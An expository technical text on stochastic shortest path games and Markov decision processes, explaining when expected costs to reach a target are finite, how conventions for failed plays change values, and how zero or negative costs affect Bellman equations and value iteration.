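An opponent can cause such a high cost. Suppose that after each tails the opponent decides how much of the current run of heads the player keeps. If the opponent always let the player keep all of it, the player would need two tosses on average for each further head, or 40 tosses for a run of 20. The worst opponent wipes out the run every time, which raises the average to 2,097,150 tosses. But it cannot make the expected cost infinite, because it cannot stop the coin from landing heads 20 times in a row.

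A small game can also have a very large value if a necessary branch is unlikely. In the running example, let the safe move succeed with probability *q* instead of 1/2. The worst-case cost then satisfies

*v*(*s*) = 1 + (1 − *q*) · (3 + *v*(*s*)), so *v*(*s*) = 4/*q* − 3.

This gives 5 for *q* = 1/2, as before, and 3,999,997 for *q* = one in a million. The value grows without limit as *q* approaches zero but is finite for every positive *q*, because *s* stays in *W* as long as the branch to the target exists. An engineer who knows that a state is in *W* can rule out an infinite expected cost, but must calculate the value to find out whether the cost is acceptable.

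### A strategy can win with probability one and still cost infinity on average

The theorem guarantees that some winning strategy has a finite expected cost, but other winning strategies may have an infinite one. In one example, the controller at state *w* can either go to the target for free or wait, which costs 1 and leaves the token at *w*. The value is zero because the controller can go to the target immediately.

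Now suppose the controller goes with probability 1/2 on its first visit to *w*, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The probability that it is still waiting after *m* visits is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · *m*/(*m* + 1) = 1/(*m* + 1).

This tends to zero, so the token reaches the target with probability one. The expected number of waits is the sum of these probabilities,

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞.

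With each visit, the controller becomes less likely to go, so no positive lower bound on the chance of success holds throughout the play, and step 1 of the proof fails.

A strategy can have the same flaw without randomising its own choices. Suppose a controller must win a coin toss to reach the target and can wait at a cost of 1 per turn. If it waits 2 turns after the first failed toss, 4 after the second, 8 after the third, and so on, the wait after each failed toss adds 1 to the expected cost, so the total is again infinite.

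A memoryless strategy treats every visit to a state in the same way, so its probability of going from *w* can't fall over time. If that probability is 1/1,000, the controller waits 999 times on average, which is wasteful but finite. In general, once the controller fixes a memoryless strategy, only the opponent and chance affect the play. If the strategy wins with probability one from some state, every state the token can then visit has a rank in this smaller game, and the same proof gives a finite bound. So every memoryless winning strategy has a finite worst-case expected cost.

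*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) describes when this problem can arise in finite one-player models. If every strategy reaches the goal with probability one, then every strategy, with or without memory, has a finite expected cost. If some strategy has a positive probability of missing the goal, as waiting forever does at *w*, another strategy with unlimited memory can reach the goal with probability one and still have an infinite expected cost.

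In *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas (2017) requires a proper strategy to have a finite expected number of steps when there are infinitely many states. In a finite problem this condition would be redundant, because every memoryless strategy that reaches the destination with probability one from every state already meets it.

### The same rule with one player, or none

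The theorem covers simpler models too, since a player that owns no states has no choices to make.

| Who has choices, besides chance | Expected cost in question | It is finite exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | the only one there is | the token reaches the target with probability one |
| controller | the lowest possible | some strategy reaches the target with probability one |
| opponent | the highest possible | every strategy reaches the target with probability one |
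| both | the lowest that the controller can guarantee | some controller strategy reaches the target with probability one against every opponent strategy |

Papers on one-player models usually state these conditions in terms of minimum and maximum probabilities. The *highest* expected cost is finite if and only if the *minimum* probability of reaching the target is one, and the *lowest* expected cost is finite if and only if the *maximum* probability is one. The highest cost is paired with the minimum probability because a player that wants a high cost wants a low probability of reaching the target.

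*Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the two costs differ as much as possible. Each attempt begins with a move that costs 1. The player can then choose a safe option, which also costs 1, succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. A risky option succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to permanent failure.

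A player that wants a low cost always takes the safe option. Each attempt costs 2 and the average number of attempts is 1/0.3, so the expected cost is 20/3. In the same model, a player that wants a high cost can take the risky option and miss the target with probability 0.5, which makes the expected cost infinite.

### What the standard works state

In their chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, Baier and colleagues give a result close to the theorem, but for one player, in finite Markov decision processes with non-negative integer costs. Section 28.2.7 defines the cost of a path that misses the target as infinite, even if only finitely many of its moves cost anything. An unnumbered remark then states that the maximum expected cost is finite if and only if the minimum probability of reaching the target is one. Baier and colleagues derive an infinite cost from a positive probability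 of missing the target, but for the converse they say only that the proof is "not as obvious". The argument about blocks of steps supplies the missing proof, and it works for any non-negative costs.

The chapter uses the equivalence in section 28.4.2. Its algorithm first finds the states where the minimum probability of reaching the target is one and sets the maximum expected cost of all other states to infinity. It then calculates numerical values only for the remaining states.

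The documentation of PRISM, one of the most widely used programs for probabilistic model checking, states the rule without proof for both the maximum and the minimum expected cost. It does so in answer to a common question from users, who ask why their expected reward is infinite. PRISM uses "reward" for any quantity that accumulates along a path, including time and cost.

Bertrand and colleagues' textbook treats the cost of reaching a target separately from almost-sure reachability. Section 4.5 covers shortest path games, which involve this cost but no chance. Section 5.1 covers almost-sure reachability with one player and chance, and chapter 6 covers stochastic games. No section title in chapter 5 or 6 refers to the expected cost of reaching a target.

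Chapter 10 of *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) covers the proofs for the one-player case in more depth. *Computing Minimum and Maximum Reachability Times in Probabilistic Systems* (de Alfaro, 1999) studies the problem when the cost is time, with each step taking one unit.

In dynamic programming, finiteness usually follows from an assumption. Assumption 1 of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis requires that at least one proper strategy exists and that every improper memoryless strategy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. The second condition replaces the infinite charge. A further assumption, about the sets of available moves, holds automatically if these sets are finite. Under these assumptions, the lowest expected costs are finite and some proper strategy achieves them (Proposition 2). Unlike the handbook chapter, their paper also allows negative costs.

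A proper strategy must succeed from *every* state, so Assumption 1 fails if the model contains even one dead end. The running example fails it because of *D*, although the controller has a finite expected cost at both *s* and *o*. Deleting the states outside *W*, along with the moves that can lead to them, leaves a smaller problem that has a proper strategy.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the idea of a proper strategy to Eaton and Zadeh, who in 1962 studied how to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. Eaton and Zadeh turned the moving target into a fixed destination by treating the positions of the pursuer and the target together as one state. They also assumed a positive expected cost at every step before interception, so a pursuit with a positive chance of never ending has an infinite expected cost without a separate penalty. Later writers called the problem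 the "first passage problem" and "transient programming", and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis named it the stochastic shortest path problem.

*Stochastic shortest path games* extends this approach to two players. It allows controller strategies that let the opponent prolong the game forever, but its assumptions ensure that the value is finite at every state. The theorem about *W* also applies to games where only some states have finite values, and the deletion algorithm identifies those states without calculating any costs.

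## What if a play that misses the target is not charged an infinite cost?

*W* matches the set of states with finite value because a play that never reaches the target is charged an infinite cost. A different charge can give states outside *W* a finite value and change which move is best.

Chen and colleagues write their questions about games in a formal language called rPATL, which offers three charges for a play that misses the target: infinity, whatever the play actually paid, or zero. In the original running example, where the opponent cannot stay at *o*, they give these worst-case expected costs from *s*:

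| Charge for missing the target | "Always safe" | "Risky" at once | Value at *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | 5 | ∞ | 5 |
| what the play paid | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| zero | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If a play that misses the target is charged the cost it has accumulated, "risky" costs 1 whether it succeeds or fails. No strategy costs less, because the first move already costs 1. If a play that misses the target is charged zero, "risky" costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its expected cost is 0.9. No strategy has a lower expected cost, because every strategy reaches the target with probability at least 0.9 and every play that reaches it costs at least 1.

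Both charges reward a cost-minimising controller for missing the target. Suppose *s* had another move, "quit", that cost 1 and led straight to *D*. If a play that misses the target is charged the cost it has accumulated, quitting would be as good as "risky". With the zero charge, quitting would cost nothing and be the best move in the game.

Chen and colleagues intend these charges for different uses. In a case study of sensors that must agree on the best of several options, they use the infinite charge for expected running time. For energy they use the charge as paid, since a battery drains whether or not the sensors ever agree. But sensors that stopped using energy and never agreed could also satisfy a bound on energy alone. The zero charge is for a designer who uses rewards to encourage good behaviour and doesn't want to reward an algorithm that never finishes.

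### When the charge as paid gives a finite value

With this charge, a play costs infinity only if it goes on making payments for ever, where a payment is a move with positive cost. The value is finite exactly when

the controller can ensure, with probability one, that only finitely many payments occur.

If the controller cannot ensure with probability 1 that positive costs eventually stop, the opponent has a strategy that makes infinitely many positive costs occur with positive probability, whatever the controller does. A finite game has a smallest positive cost, so infinitely many positive costs add up to infinity, and the expected cost is infinite.

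For the other direction, suppose the controller can ensure it. Chen and colleagues cite the result that a memoryless strategy is then enough, and they bound the expected cost by extending earlier work. The bound also follows from the previous section's block argument, if the blocks consist of payments instead of steps.

Suppose the controller uses the memoryless strategy, and let *n* be the number of states that play can still visit. Let *A*ₖ be the set of those states from which the opponent can force at least *k* more payments with probability one. *A*₀ contains all *n* states, and each set contains the next. If two consecutive sets were equal and nonempty, the opponent could force a payment that left the token in the same set and repeat this forever, which the controller's strategy rules out. So each nonempty set has at least one more state than the next, and *A*ₙ is empty.

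From every state, then, the probability of *n* more payments is at most some number *r* below one. The probability of *j* · *n* payments is at most *r*ʲ, and adding up as before gives

expected number of payments ≤ *n*/(1 − *r*).

Multiplying by the largest cost of a single move gives a finite bound on the expected cost.

Every state in *W* meets this condition, because costs stop accumulating once the play reaches the target. Other states may meet it too, such as the dead end *D*, which has value 0 because staying there is free. If each stay in *D* cost 1, "risky" would have infinite expected cost again and the value at *s* would go back to 5. More generally, if every move before arrival has a positive cost, a play that misses the target has infinite total cost anyway, so adding up the actual costs gives the same result as assigning an infinite cost to a miss.

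Whether the value is finite can therefore depend on the individual costs, which it did not under the infinite charge. Take the changed game in which the opponent may stay at *o*. Under the infinite charge, *o* has infinite value whatever a stay costs. If a play is instead charged only the costs along it, the value of *o* is infinite when staying has a positive cost, but 4 when staying is free. In the free case the opponent gains nothing by waiting, so it returns the token at a cost of 3, and the controller plays "risky" at a cost of 1.

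### When the zero charge gives a finite value

If a play that misses the target is charged zero, the accumulated cost counts only when the token reaches the target. An opponent who wants a high total therefore has to build up cost and then let the token arrive.

Suppose each stay at *o* costs 1. The opponent can stay a thousand times and then return the token to *s*, where either of the controller's moves reaches the target immediately with probability at least 1/2, so the expected cost from *o* is at least 500. Since the opponent can stay any number of times before returning, the value at *o* is infinite, even though staying forever would cost nothing.

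Chen and colleagues prove a condition for the player who wants a high total. With the roles exchanged, it says that the controller's value is finite exactly when

the controller can ensure, with probability one, that only finitely many payments occur at states from which the opponent can still force arrival with positive probability.

Costs incurred at other states are harmless, because the controller can keep the token away from the target from there on, which makes the total cost zero. Under the zero charge, adding a cost for each stay in *D* would make no difference, because the target can't be reached from *D*.

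The zero charge makes more sense for a player who collects rewards and keeps them only on arrival. The value is then infinite if, with positive probability, the player can pass through rewarding states for ever while still having a chance of forcing arrival. For example, suppose each wait in the state *w* from the previous section earns 1 and the player can go to the target at any time. Waiting *n* times and then going to the target earns *n*, so the value is infinite. No fixed number of waits achieves this value, and waiting for ever earns zero. The randomised strategy from that section achieves it because it reaches the target with probability one and its expected number of waits is infinite.

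### Why a collector may need to count

Chen and colleagues give a small game in which the best strategy needs memory when a play that misses the target is charged zero. Each visit to one particular state earns 1. The player can then stop, which moves the token to the target and keeps everything earned so far, or continue. Continuing returns the token to the same state with probability 0.9 and loses everything with probability 0.1.

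A memoryless player must stop with the same probability *x* on every visit. The expected reward is

*x* / (0.1 + 0.9*x*)²,

which is highest at *x* = 1/9, where it equals 25/9, or about 2.78.

A player who counts visits can do better. With *k* points, stopping secures *k*, and continuing for one more visit is worth 0.9(*k* + 1) on average. Continuing is better while *k* is below 9, and at 9 the two are equal, because the risk of losing everything stays the same while the number of points at risk grows. So the player should continue eight times and stop on the ninth visit, which earns 9 · 0.9⁸, or about 3.87, on average.

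Chen and colleagues show that, in a game with a finite value, the player only needs to track the accumulated cost up to a bound, beyond which the player should maximise the probability of reaching the target. Their general formula gives a bound of 100 in the small game, where 9 is enough, and in the worst case the bound grows exponentially with the size of the game. Memoryless strategies are enough if a play that misses the target is charged either an infinite cost or the cost it has accumulated.

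### Putting a finite price on failure

If no strategy reaches the target with probability one, charging an infinite cost for a miss makes every strategy's expected cost infinite. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, look for better ways to rank strategies in one-player planning problems. A dead end is a state from which no strategy has any chance of reaching the goal.

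One of their proposals is a finite penalty for missing the target. In their example, somebody remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A scheduled flight is far cheaper but has a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the scheduled flight is the better choice.

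In this model, the player may also give up at any time and take the penalty. Without that option, a state with a small chance of reaching the target could have a higher cost than a dead end, because the player would incur the cost of the attempt and then probably the penalty as well.

Giving up works like an extra move that leads to the goal for a fixed price. Kolobov and colleagues use this to turn the problem into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, in which the goal is within reach from every state and all values are finite. (In a game, the controller would also have to be able to give up during the opponent's turn. Otherwise an opponent who may stay at *o* could hold the token there.)

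Let the penalty be *K* in the original running example, with the opponent charging 3 for each return. Giving up at once costs *K*, "risky" costs 1 + *K*/10, and "always safe" costs 5. So the controller should

- give up if *K* is below 10/9;
- play "risky" if *K* is between 10/9 and 40;
- play "safe" if *K* is above 40.

At *K* = 40, "risky" and "safe" both have an expected cost of 5, although "risky" misses the target a tenth of the time and "safe" reaches it with probability one. Kolobov and colleagues give a starker example with a penalty of 4, in which one move costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. Both have an expected cost of 3. The penalty accounts for the chance of success only through the expected cost, so it cannot distinguish between options whose expected costs are equal.

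Even a very large penalty can be too small. If "risky" failed only once in a million times, the controller would prefer it to "safe" for any penalty up to 4 million. Kolobov and colleagues prove that, in their one-player setting, there is always a finite threshold above which the best strategies are exactly those that put the probability of success first and cost second. They know of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but a guess may be good enough in practice. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 gave a strategy that was optimal by both standards, and the calculation was at least ten times faster than optimising the two goals directly.

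### Probability first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this order of priorities with an ascent of Mount Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, and the climbers put no finite price on their lives. They should choose the cheapest of the plans with the highest chance of success. Such an objective is called lexicographic because, like the ordering of words in a dictionary, it uses the second criterion only to break ties in the first.

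It gives a sensible choice in both versions of the running example. In the original game, the choice is "safe", which reaches the target with probability 1 and has expected cost 5. If the opponent may stay at *o*, the choice is "risky", which reaches the target with probability 0.9.

For one player, the calculation has two stages. The first finds *P*(*s*), the highest probability of success from each state *s*, and discards every move that lowers it. The second minimises the expected cost of the plays that succeed. To do this it removes the dead ends and replaces the probability *p* of each step from *s* to *t* by

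*p* · *P*(*t*) / *P*(*s*).

The new probability of a step is its probability given that the play eventually reaches the target. Suppose a move leads to *x* or *y* with probability 1/2 each, and the chances of reaching the target from there are 0.9 and 0.3. The chance before the move is 0.6, so the new probability of moving to *x* is (0.5 × 0.9)/0.6 = 0.75, and that of moving to *y* is 0.25.

The method's weakness is that no saving in cost can make up for even the smallest loss in the probability of reaching the target. It would choose a route that costs a million and succeeds with probability 0.900001 over one that costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9. That may be the right choice on Everest, but it is hardly the right one for the concert.

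Ignoring the cost of failed plays can also lead to a bad choice of plan. Suppose two plans each succeed half the time. One costs 1 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, and the other costs 2 either way. The first plan is better under Kolobov and colleagues' rule, although its average cost is 500.5. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also minimise cost among the strategies with the highest probability of success, but they count the cost of running into dead ends. Their methods were up to ten times faster than the best earlier ones.

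### The expected cost given arrival

One can also average over successful plays without first maximising their probability. The conditional expected cost is

E[*C* | arrival] = (expected cost with the zero charge) / (probability of arrival).

*Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* motivates such averages with the worst-case questions of how long a program can run, given that it stops, and how much repairs can cost, given that a certain failure occurs. An infinite charge would give no useful answer to the first question for a program that sometimes runs forever, and the second question concerns an event that designers hope will be rare.

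The conditional average can be a very poor guide to choosing moves. In the running example, it is 5 for "safe" and 0.9/0.9 = 1 for "risky", and it would still be 1 for "risky" if that move succeeded only once in a million tries. A controller can also lower its average by deliberately missing the target whenever a play's cost gets high, so that only low-cost plays count. This problem disappears if every strategy has the same probability of reaching the target, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

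The same incentive affects a player who wants a high average. In an example from the paper, a coin toss decides between two branches. In one, the token reaches the goal with a reward of *r*, and the player has no choice. In the other, the player can go to the goal at once or gamble first. Each gamble earns 1, but half the time it ends in failure. A player who plans to gamble *n* times and then go to the goal has a conditional expected reward of

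*r* + (*n* − *r*) / (2ⁿ + 1).

The best number of gambles is *r* + 2, so the player should gamble twice if the other branch gives a reward of 0 and three times if it gives 1. By the time the player gambles, that branch can no longer be reached, but its reward still affects the decision because it is part of the same average. Reaching the target with a low reward would lower the average, while a play that misses the target is left out of it.

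Whether the maximum is finite also depends on where play begins. From the start of the game, it is finite for every *r*. If play begins in the gambling branch, the average after *n* gambles is exactly *n*, so it has no upper limit. Under the infinite charge, by contrast, a state has infinite value whenever chance can lead from it to another state with infinite value.

An algorithm in the same paper checks in polynomial time whether the maximum is finite. Deciding whether the maximum exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

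## What goes wrong when some costs are zero or negative?

Suppose that at a state *z* the controller can either stay at cost 0 or move to the target at cost 1. The state belongs to *W*, and its value is 1 under the infinite-charge convention. The controller can stay for any finite number of steps without adding to the cost, but staying forever has infinite cost, so it must eventually move to the target and incur the cost of 1.

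The usual way to calculate such a value is to solve the Bellman equations. They set each state's value to its immediate cost plus the value of what follows, under the best move of the player who chooses there. The two equations that gave the value 5 in the running example were of this kind. Here there is only one,

*x* = min(*x*, 1),

where the *x* on the right stands for staying and the 1 for going. The number 1 solves it, but so do 0, 1/2, −7 and every other number up to 1.

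When some moves are free, the value is still finite exactly in *W*, because the bound *c* · *n*/*p*ⁿ on the expected cost uses only the largest cost of a move, *c*. But the equation for the value may then have more than one solution. In one example, the controller can stay in a state or go to the target at cost 1. If staying also costs 1, the equation is *x* = min(1 + *x*, 1), and its only finite solution is 1 because no finite number equals itself plus 1. If staying is free, the equation is *x* = min(*x*, 1). The wrong value 1/2 also satisfies it, because staying costs nothing and leads back to a state assigned 1/2.

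This affects value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly puts the current numbers into the right-hand side of the equations. Starting from 0, it calculates min(0, 1) = 0 and stays there, although no strategy reaches the target for less than 1. Starting from 100, it gets to 1 in a single step. Even the correct value, *x* = 1, is not enough to find a good strategy, because staying and going look equally good, and a controller that always breaks the tie by staying never reaches the target.

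Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse this one-player example for any cost of staying and any cost of going. Their basic optimal cost counts only the costs of the moves made, with no infinite charge for missing the target, so at *z* it is 0, which the player achieves by staying forever. They also define the lowest cost over proper strategies alone, which is 1 at *z* and matches the expected-cost value. With non-negative costs and finitely many moves, iteration from zero always converges to the basic optimal cost, so at *z* it gives 0 instead of the expected-cost value of 1.

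### Three repairs

One repair is to take the greatest solution. Delete the states outside *W*, and let *x* be any finite solution for the rest, with *x* = 0 at the target. Suppose the controller plays some memoryless strategy that wins with probability one, while the opponent always picks a move that attains the maximum in the equations for *x*. The controller's moves may be worse than the best ones, so at each step the cost plus the expected *x* of the next state is at least the current *x*. After *k* steps,

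*x*(start) ≤ expected cost of the first *k* steps + expected *x* of the state reached by then.

As *k* grows, the probability that the token has not arrived tends to zero, and so does the last term. Hence *x*(start) is at most the worst-case expected cost of the controller's strategy. This bound holds for every memoryless winning strategy, and one of them attains the value. So no solution is greater than the value, which is itself a solution.

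For one player, Bertsekas and Yu prove that iteration converges to this greatest solution from any finite starting values that are at least as large in every state. Bertsekas extends the analysis to infinitely many states and shows that, when costs are non-negative, the optimal cost over all strategies is the smallest solution within a suitable class of functions, and the optimal cost over proper strategies is the largest.

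The starting values must be finite, because in the running example a calculation that starts with infinity at both *s* and *o* stays at infinity. The bound *c* · *n*/*p*ⁿ is large enough to be a safe starting value, though it is often very high.

A second repair is to add a small cost δ to every step. The equation at *z* becomes *x* = min(*x* + δ, 1 + δ), whose only finite solution is 1 + δ. Bertsekas and Yu show that the solution of the altered problem tends to the optimal cost over proper strategies as δ shrinks to zero. This works because a proper strategy takes a finite number of steps on average, so its total added cost vanishes with δ, whereas a strategy that may go on forever incurs the added cost at every step it continues.

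The longer play lasts, the smaller δ has to be. For example, suppose a player tosses a coin for free until it shows 30 heads in a row, then pays 1 to move to the target. The value of this game is 1. A surcharge of one millionth per step would raise it to about 2,148, because the player needs more than two billion tosses on average.

The third repair removes zero-cost loops before any calculation. It uses end components, which are sets of states where play can be kept forever and every state can be reached from every other. If all moves inside an end component have zero cost and only the controller and chance move there, the controller can get from any of its states to any other with probability one at no cost. All its states then have the same value, so they can be merged into one state that keeps only the moves leading out. At *z* this deletes the option of staying and leaves *x* = 1.

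Bertsekas and Yu mention this treatment of free cycles in shortest path algorithms. Their own method, for problems with non-negative costs, instead merges into the target every state from which the controller can avoid all further costs, whether or not it arrives. To find these states, they start with the states that have a free move and repeatedly discard any state where every free move might lead out of the set. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The merged problem has a unique solution, but it leaves out the infinite charge for never reaching the target. It would make *z* part of the target and give it the value 0.

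### Why merging fails when the opponent owns an exit

Suppose the controller owns state *a*, the opponent owns state *b*, and moving between them costs nothing in either direction. Each player can also move from its own state to the target, at a fixed cost to the controller. The two states form a zero-cost end component, and their values depend on which exit costs more.

| Cost of leaving from *a* | Cost of leaving from *b* | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
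|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the controller leaves from *a* at a cost of 1. At *b*, the opponent also leaves, because that costs the controller 3, while sending the token back to *a* would cost the controller only 1. A merged state has only one value, so merging *a* and *b* would give the wrong value for at least one of them.

In the second row, the opponent never uses its own exit. It keeps returning the token to *a* until the controller pays 3. The Bellman equations are now

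*v*(*a*) = min(3, *v*(*b*)), *v*(*b*) = max(1, *v*(*a*)),

and they hold whenever *v*(*a*) and *v*(*b*) are the same number between 1 and 3. Iteration from zero stops at 1. Here merging would be correct, provided that the merged state kept only the controller's exit. But in a larger game the exits lead to other states whose values are still unknown, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which row applies.

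It is not even enough for every exit to be at a controller state. Suppose the opponent, at *b*, chooses between two controller states, the first with an exit of cost 1 and the second with an exit of cost 3, and the controller can return from either to *b* at zero cost. The opponent always chooses the second. The value is 1 at the first state and 3 at both the second state and *b*.

The same problem arises when computing the probability of arrival, but there the controller wants a high number, so the misleading solutions lie above the true value. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) explains that end components can make iteration from above stop at a solution that is too high. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2018) shows that merging, which works for one player, fails in general for two because states in the same end component can have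 different values. It instead uses deflating, which keeps the graph unchanged and lowers the estimates inside a component to what the controller can get by leaving. Merging is still allowed once a component is known to be of the harmless kind. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) adapts deflating to games with simultaneous moves, where the components need a different definition because good strategies may have to be random.

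### When waiting pays

Now suppose staying at *z* has a cost of −1, while going still has a cost of 1. A controller that stays *n* times and then goes has a total cost of 1 − *n*, and *n* can be arbitrarily large. The value is therefore −∞, even though the controller could reach the target on its first move.

Waiting a fixed number of times never attains this value, since one more wait is always better, and waiting forever incurs the infinite charge. The Bellman equation, *x* = min(*x* − 1, 1), has no finite solution.

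Negative costs split the question of finiteness into two:

- Is the value below +∞?
- Is it above −∞?

*W* is still the answer to the first question. Inside *W*, the bound *c* · *n*/*p*ⁿ still holds if *c* is the largest absolute value of any cost. Outside *W*, the opponent can make the infinite charge occur with positive probability. The only new difficulty is that a strategy might also have infinite expected earnings, which makes its expected cost ∞ − ∞. The theorem still holds if such a strategy is assigned an expected cost of +∞, and Bertsekas and Yu use the same rule for such sums in their equations.

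The second question depends on the sizes of the costs, so an algorithm that considers only which moves are possible cannot answer it. Chance makes the question harder. Suppose the controller can either stop for free or play a round that costs 1 or −1 with equal probability. It can play until its total cost is −1,000 and then stop. A fair random walk reaches every level with probability one, so this strategy stops with probability one. The same argument works for any lower target, so the value is −∞ even though each round has an expected cost of zero.

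The Bellman equation for this game is *x* = min(*x*, 0), whose greatest solution is 0, so taking the greatest solution is no longer a safe repair when costs can be negative. But 0 is the right answer under Bertsekas and Yu's definition of a strategy's cost, which takes the expected cost of the first *N* steps and then lets *N* grow. After any fixed number of rounds, the plays that have stopped 1,000 ahead are balanced by those still behind, so the expected total is exactly zero. With non-negative costs, the two definitions always agree when play reaches the target with probability one.

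### The theorem of Patek and Bertsekas

In *Stochastic shortest path games*, Patek and Bertsekas found conditions under which none of these troubles occur, even if some costs are zero or negative. They allow simultaneous moves, so turn-based games are a special case. Besides technical conditions on the available moves, they make two assumptions:

1. The controller has a strategy that reaches the target with probability one from every state, whatever the opponent does.
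2. If a pair of strategies leaves a positive probability of never arriving from some state, then the controller's expected cost is infinite from at least one state.

The first assumption implies that every state is in *W*. The second replaces the infinite charge, like its one-player counterpart in the work of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Both assumptions refer to strategies that may depend only on the current state and the number of steps so far.

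Under these assumptions, every state has a finite value, and each player has a memoryless strategy that attains it. The values are the unique solution of the Bellman equations, and both value iteration and policy iteration converge to them. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the worst-case cost of the controller's current strategy and switching to better moves. It has to start from a strategy that reaches the target whatever the opponent does.

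Four games, each with a single state besides the target, show what each assumption contributes. In the table, "endless play" refers to the actual costs before any extra charge for missing the target, while the values include that charge.

| Choice at the state | Can the controller force arrival? | Does endless play cost infinity? | Value | Finite solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| controller stays for 1 or goes for 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 only |
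| controller stays for free or goes for 1 | yes | no | 1 | every number up to 1 |
| controller is paid 1 to stay or goes for 1 | yes | no | −∞ | none |
| opponent stays at a cost of 1 or goes for 1 | no | yes | +∞ | none |

Negative costs cause no problems as long as no player can gain by repeating them. If staying costs 1 and going costs −5, the equation is *x* = min(*x* + 1, −5), and its only finite solution is −5. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare restates the corresponding one-player assumptions for problems without chance. Every state must have a path to the target, and the costs around every cycle must add up to more than zero, though individual steps may have negative costs.

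The proof of uniqueness compares two supposed solutions, *x* and *y*. The controller follows the moves that are best under *y*. These moves may not be best under *x*, so using them in the equations can only raise *x* or leave it unchanged. If the strategy reaches the target, repeating this step makes the numbers converge to *y*, so *x* ≤ *y*. Exchanging the two solutions gives *y* ≤ *x*. At *z* with free staying, the argument fails for *y* = 1/2 because the best move under this solution is to stay, and a controller that always stays never reaches the target.

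### Weaker conditions

Yu (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning*, finds that both assumptions suit games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader but are too restrictive for many others. The first favours the controller by assuming it can end the game against any opponent, and the second favours the opponent by assuming endless play always hurts the controller.

Yu's own conditions are the same for both players. Each player must have a memoryless strategy that protects it from an infinite loss against every memoryless strategy of the other. If the game may go on forever under a pair of memoryless strategies, that pair must also give a cost of +∞ or −∞ from at least one state, which gives one player a reason to avoid it. These conditions cover every game that satisfies the original assumptions and many more. They again imply that there is a unique finite solution, that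 both players have memoryless optimal strategies, and that value iteration converges.

Yu's conditions admit more games, but under them a finite value no longer guarantees that the controller can force arrival at the target. Suppose the opponent can stay, at cost −1 to the controller each time, or go to the target, at cost 1. Yu's conditions hold, and the equation *x* = max(*x* − 1, 1) has the unique solution 1. The opponent goes at once, since staying would only lower the controller's total cost. Under the infinite-charge convention, the opponent would instead stay forever and the value would be +∞. The state is outside *W* because the opponent can prevent arrival, even though its value in Yu's setting is finite.

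The conditions are also not necessary. In one of Yu's examples, every move has zero cost and either player can end the game at any step. Endless play has zero total cost, which violates the last condition, but the equation has 0 as its only solution.

For one player, Bertsekas and Yu drop the requirement that endless play have infinite cost. They assume only that some proper strategy exists and that the optimal cost, with no infinite charge for endless play, is finite at every state. The optimal cost over proper strategies then solves the Bellman equations, and no other solution is at least as large at every state. If there are finitely many moves, some proper strategy attains this cost. Ordinary policy iteration may stop at the wrong strategy or alternate between two, but a version that adds a shrinking δ to the cost of every step finds an optimal proper strategy after finitely many rounds.

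When costs have mixed signs and play involves chance, the optimal cost over *all* strategies may not even solve the Bellman equation. In an example from the same paper, a fair coin sends play into one of two endless loops. In each loop the running total alternates between 1 and −1, and one loop's total is 1 whenever the other's is −1. Bertsekas and Yu define the cost of an endless play as the highest value to which its expected total keeps returning, so each loop costs 1. Averaged over the coin toss, the two totals always cancel, so the cost from the start is 0, but the Bellman equation requires it to be 1, the average of the two loops' costs.

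### Games without chance

In *To Reach or not to Reach?*, Brihaye, Geeraerts, Haddad and Monmege study the two finiteness questions separately for turn-based games without chance, which they call min-cost reachability games. Costs are integers and may be negative, and a play that never reaches the target has infinite cost.

The states with value +∞ are those from which the controller cannot force arrival at the target. In a game without chance, the usual backward search from the target identifies them in polynomial time, because it finds every state from which the controller can force arrival.

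Among the remaining states, the value is −∞ exactly where the controller can force a negative average cost per step, because it can do this for as long as it likes before heading for the target. Deciding whether a state has value −∞ is therefore as hard as solving a mean-payoff game, in which the players compete over the long-run average. Brihaye and colleagues give a pseudo-polynomial method, whose running time can grow in proportion to the size of the costs and not just to their number of digits.

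Their algorithm starts with 0 at the target and +∞ everywhere else, which works here because no chance state averages an infinite number with a finite one. The estimates then fall towards the greatest solution. If an estimate drops below −(*n* − 1) · *c*, where *n* is the number of states and *c* is the largest absolute value of any cost, the algorithm sets it to −∞. An estimate that low means the controller can force a negative-cost cycle and still reach the target afterwards.

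If no state has value −∞, both players have optimal strategies from every state with a finite value, and the opponent's can be memoryless. Brihaye and colleagues show that the controller may need memory, which it never does with non-negative costs, using a game like this one. At *f* the controller can move to the target or to *g*, both at cost 0. At *g* the opponent can move to the target at cost −100 or return to *f* at cost −1.

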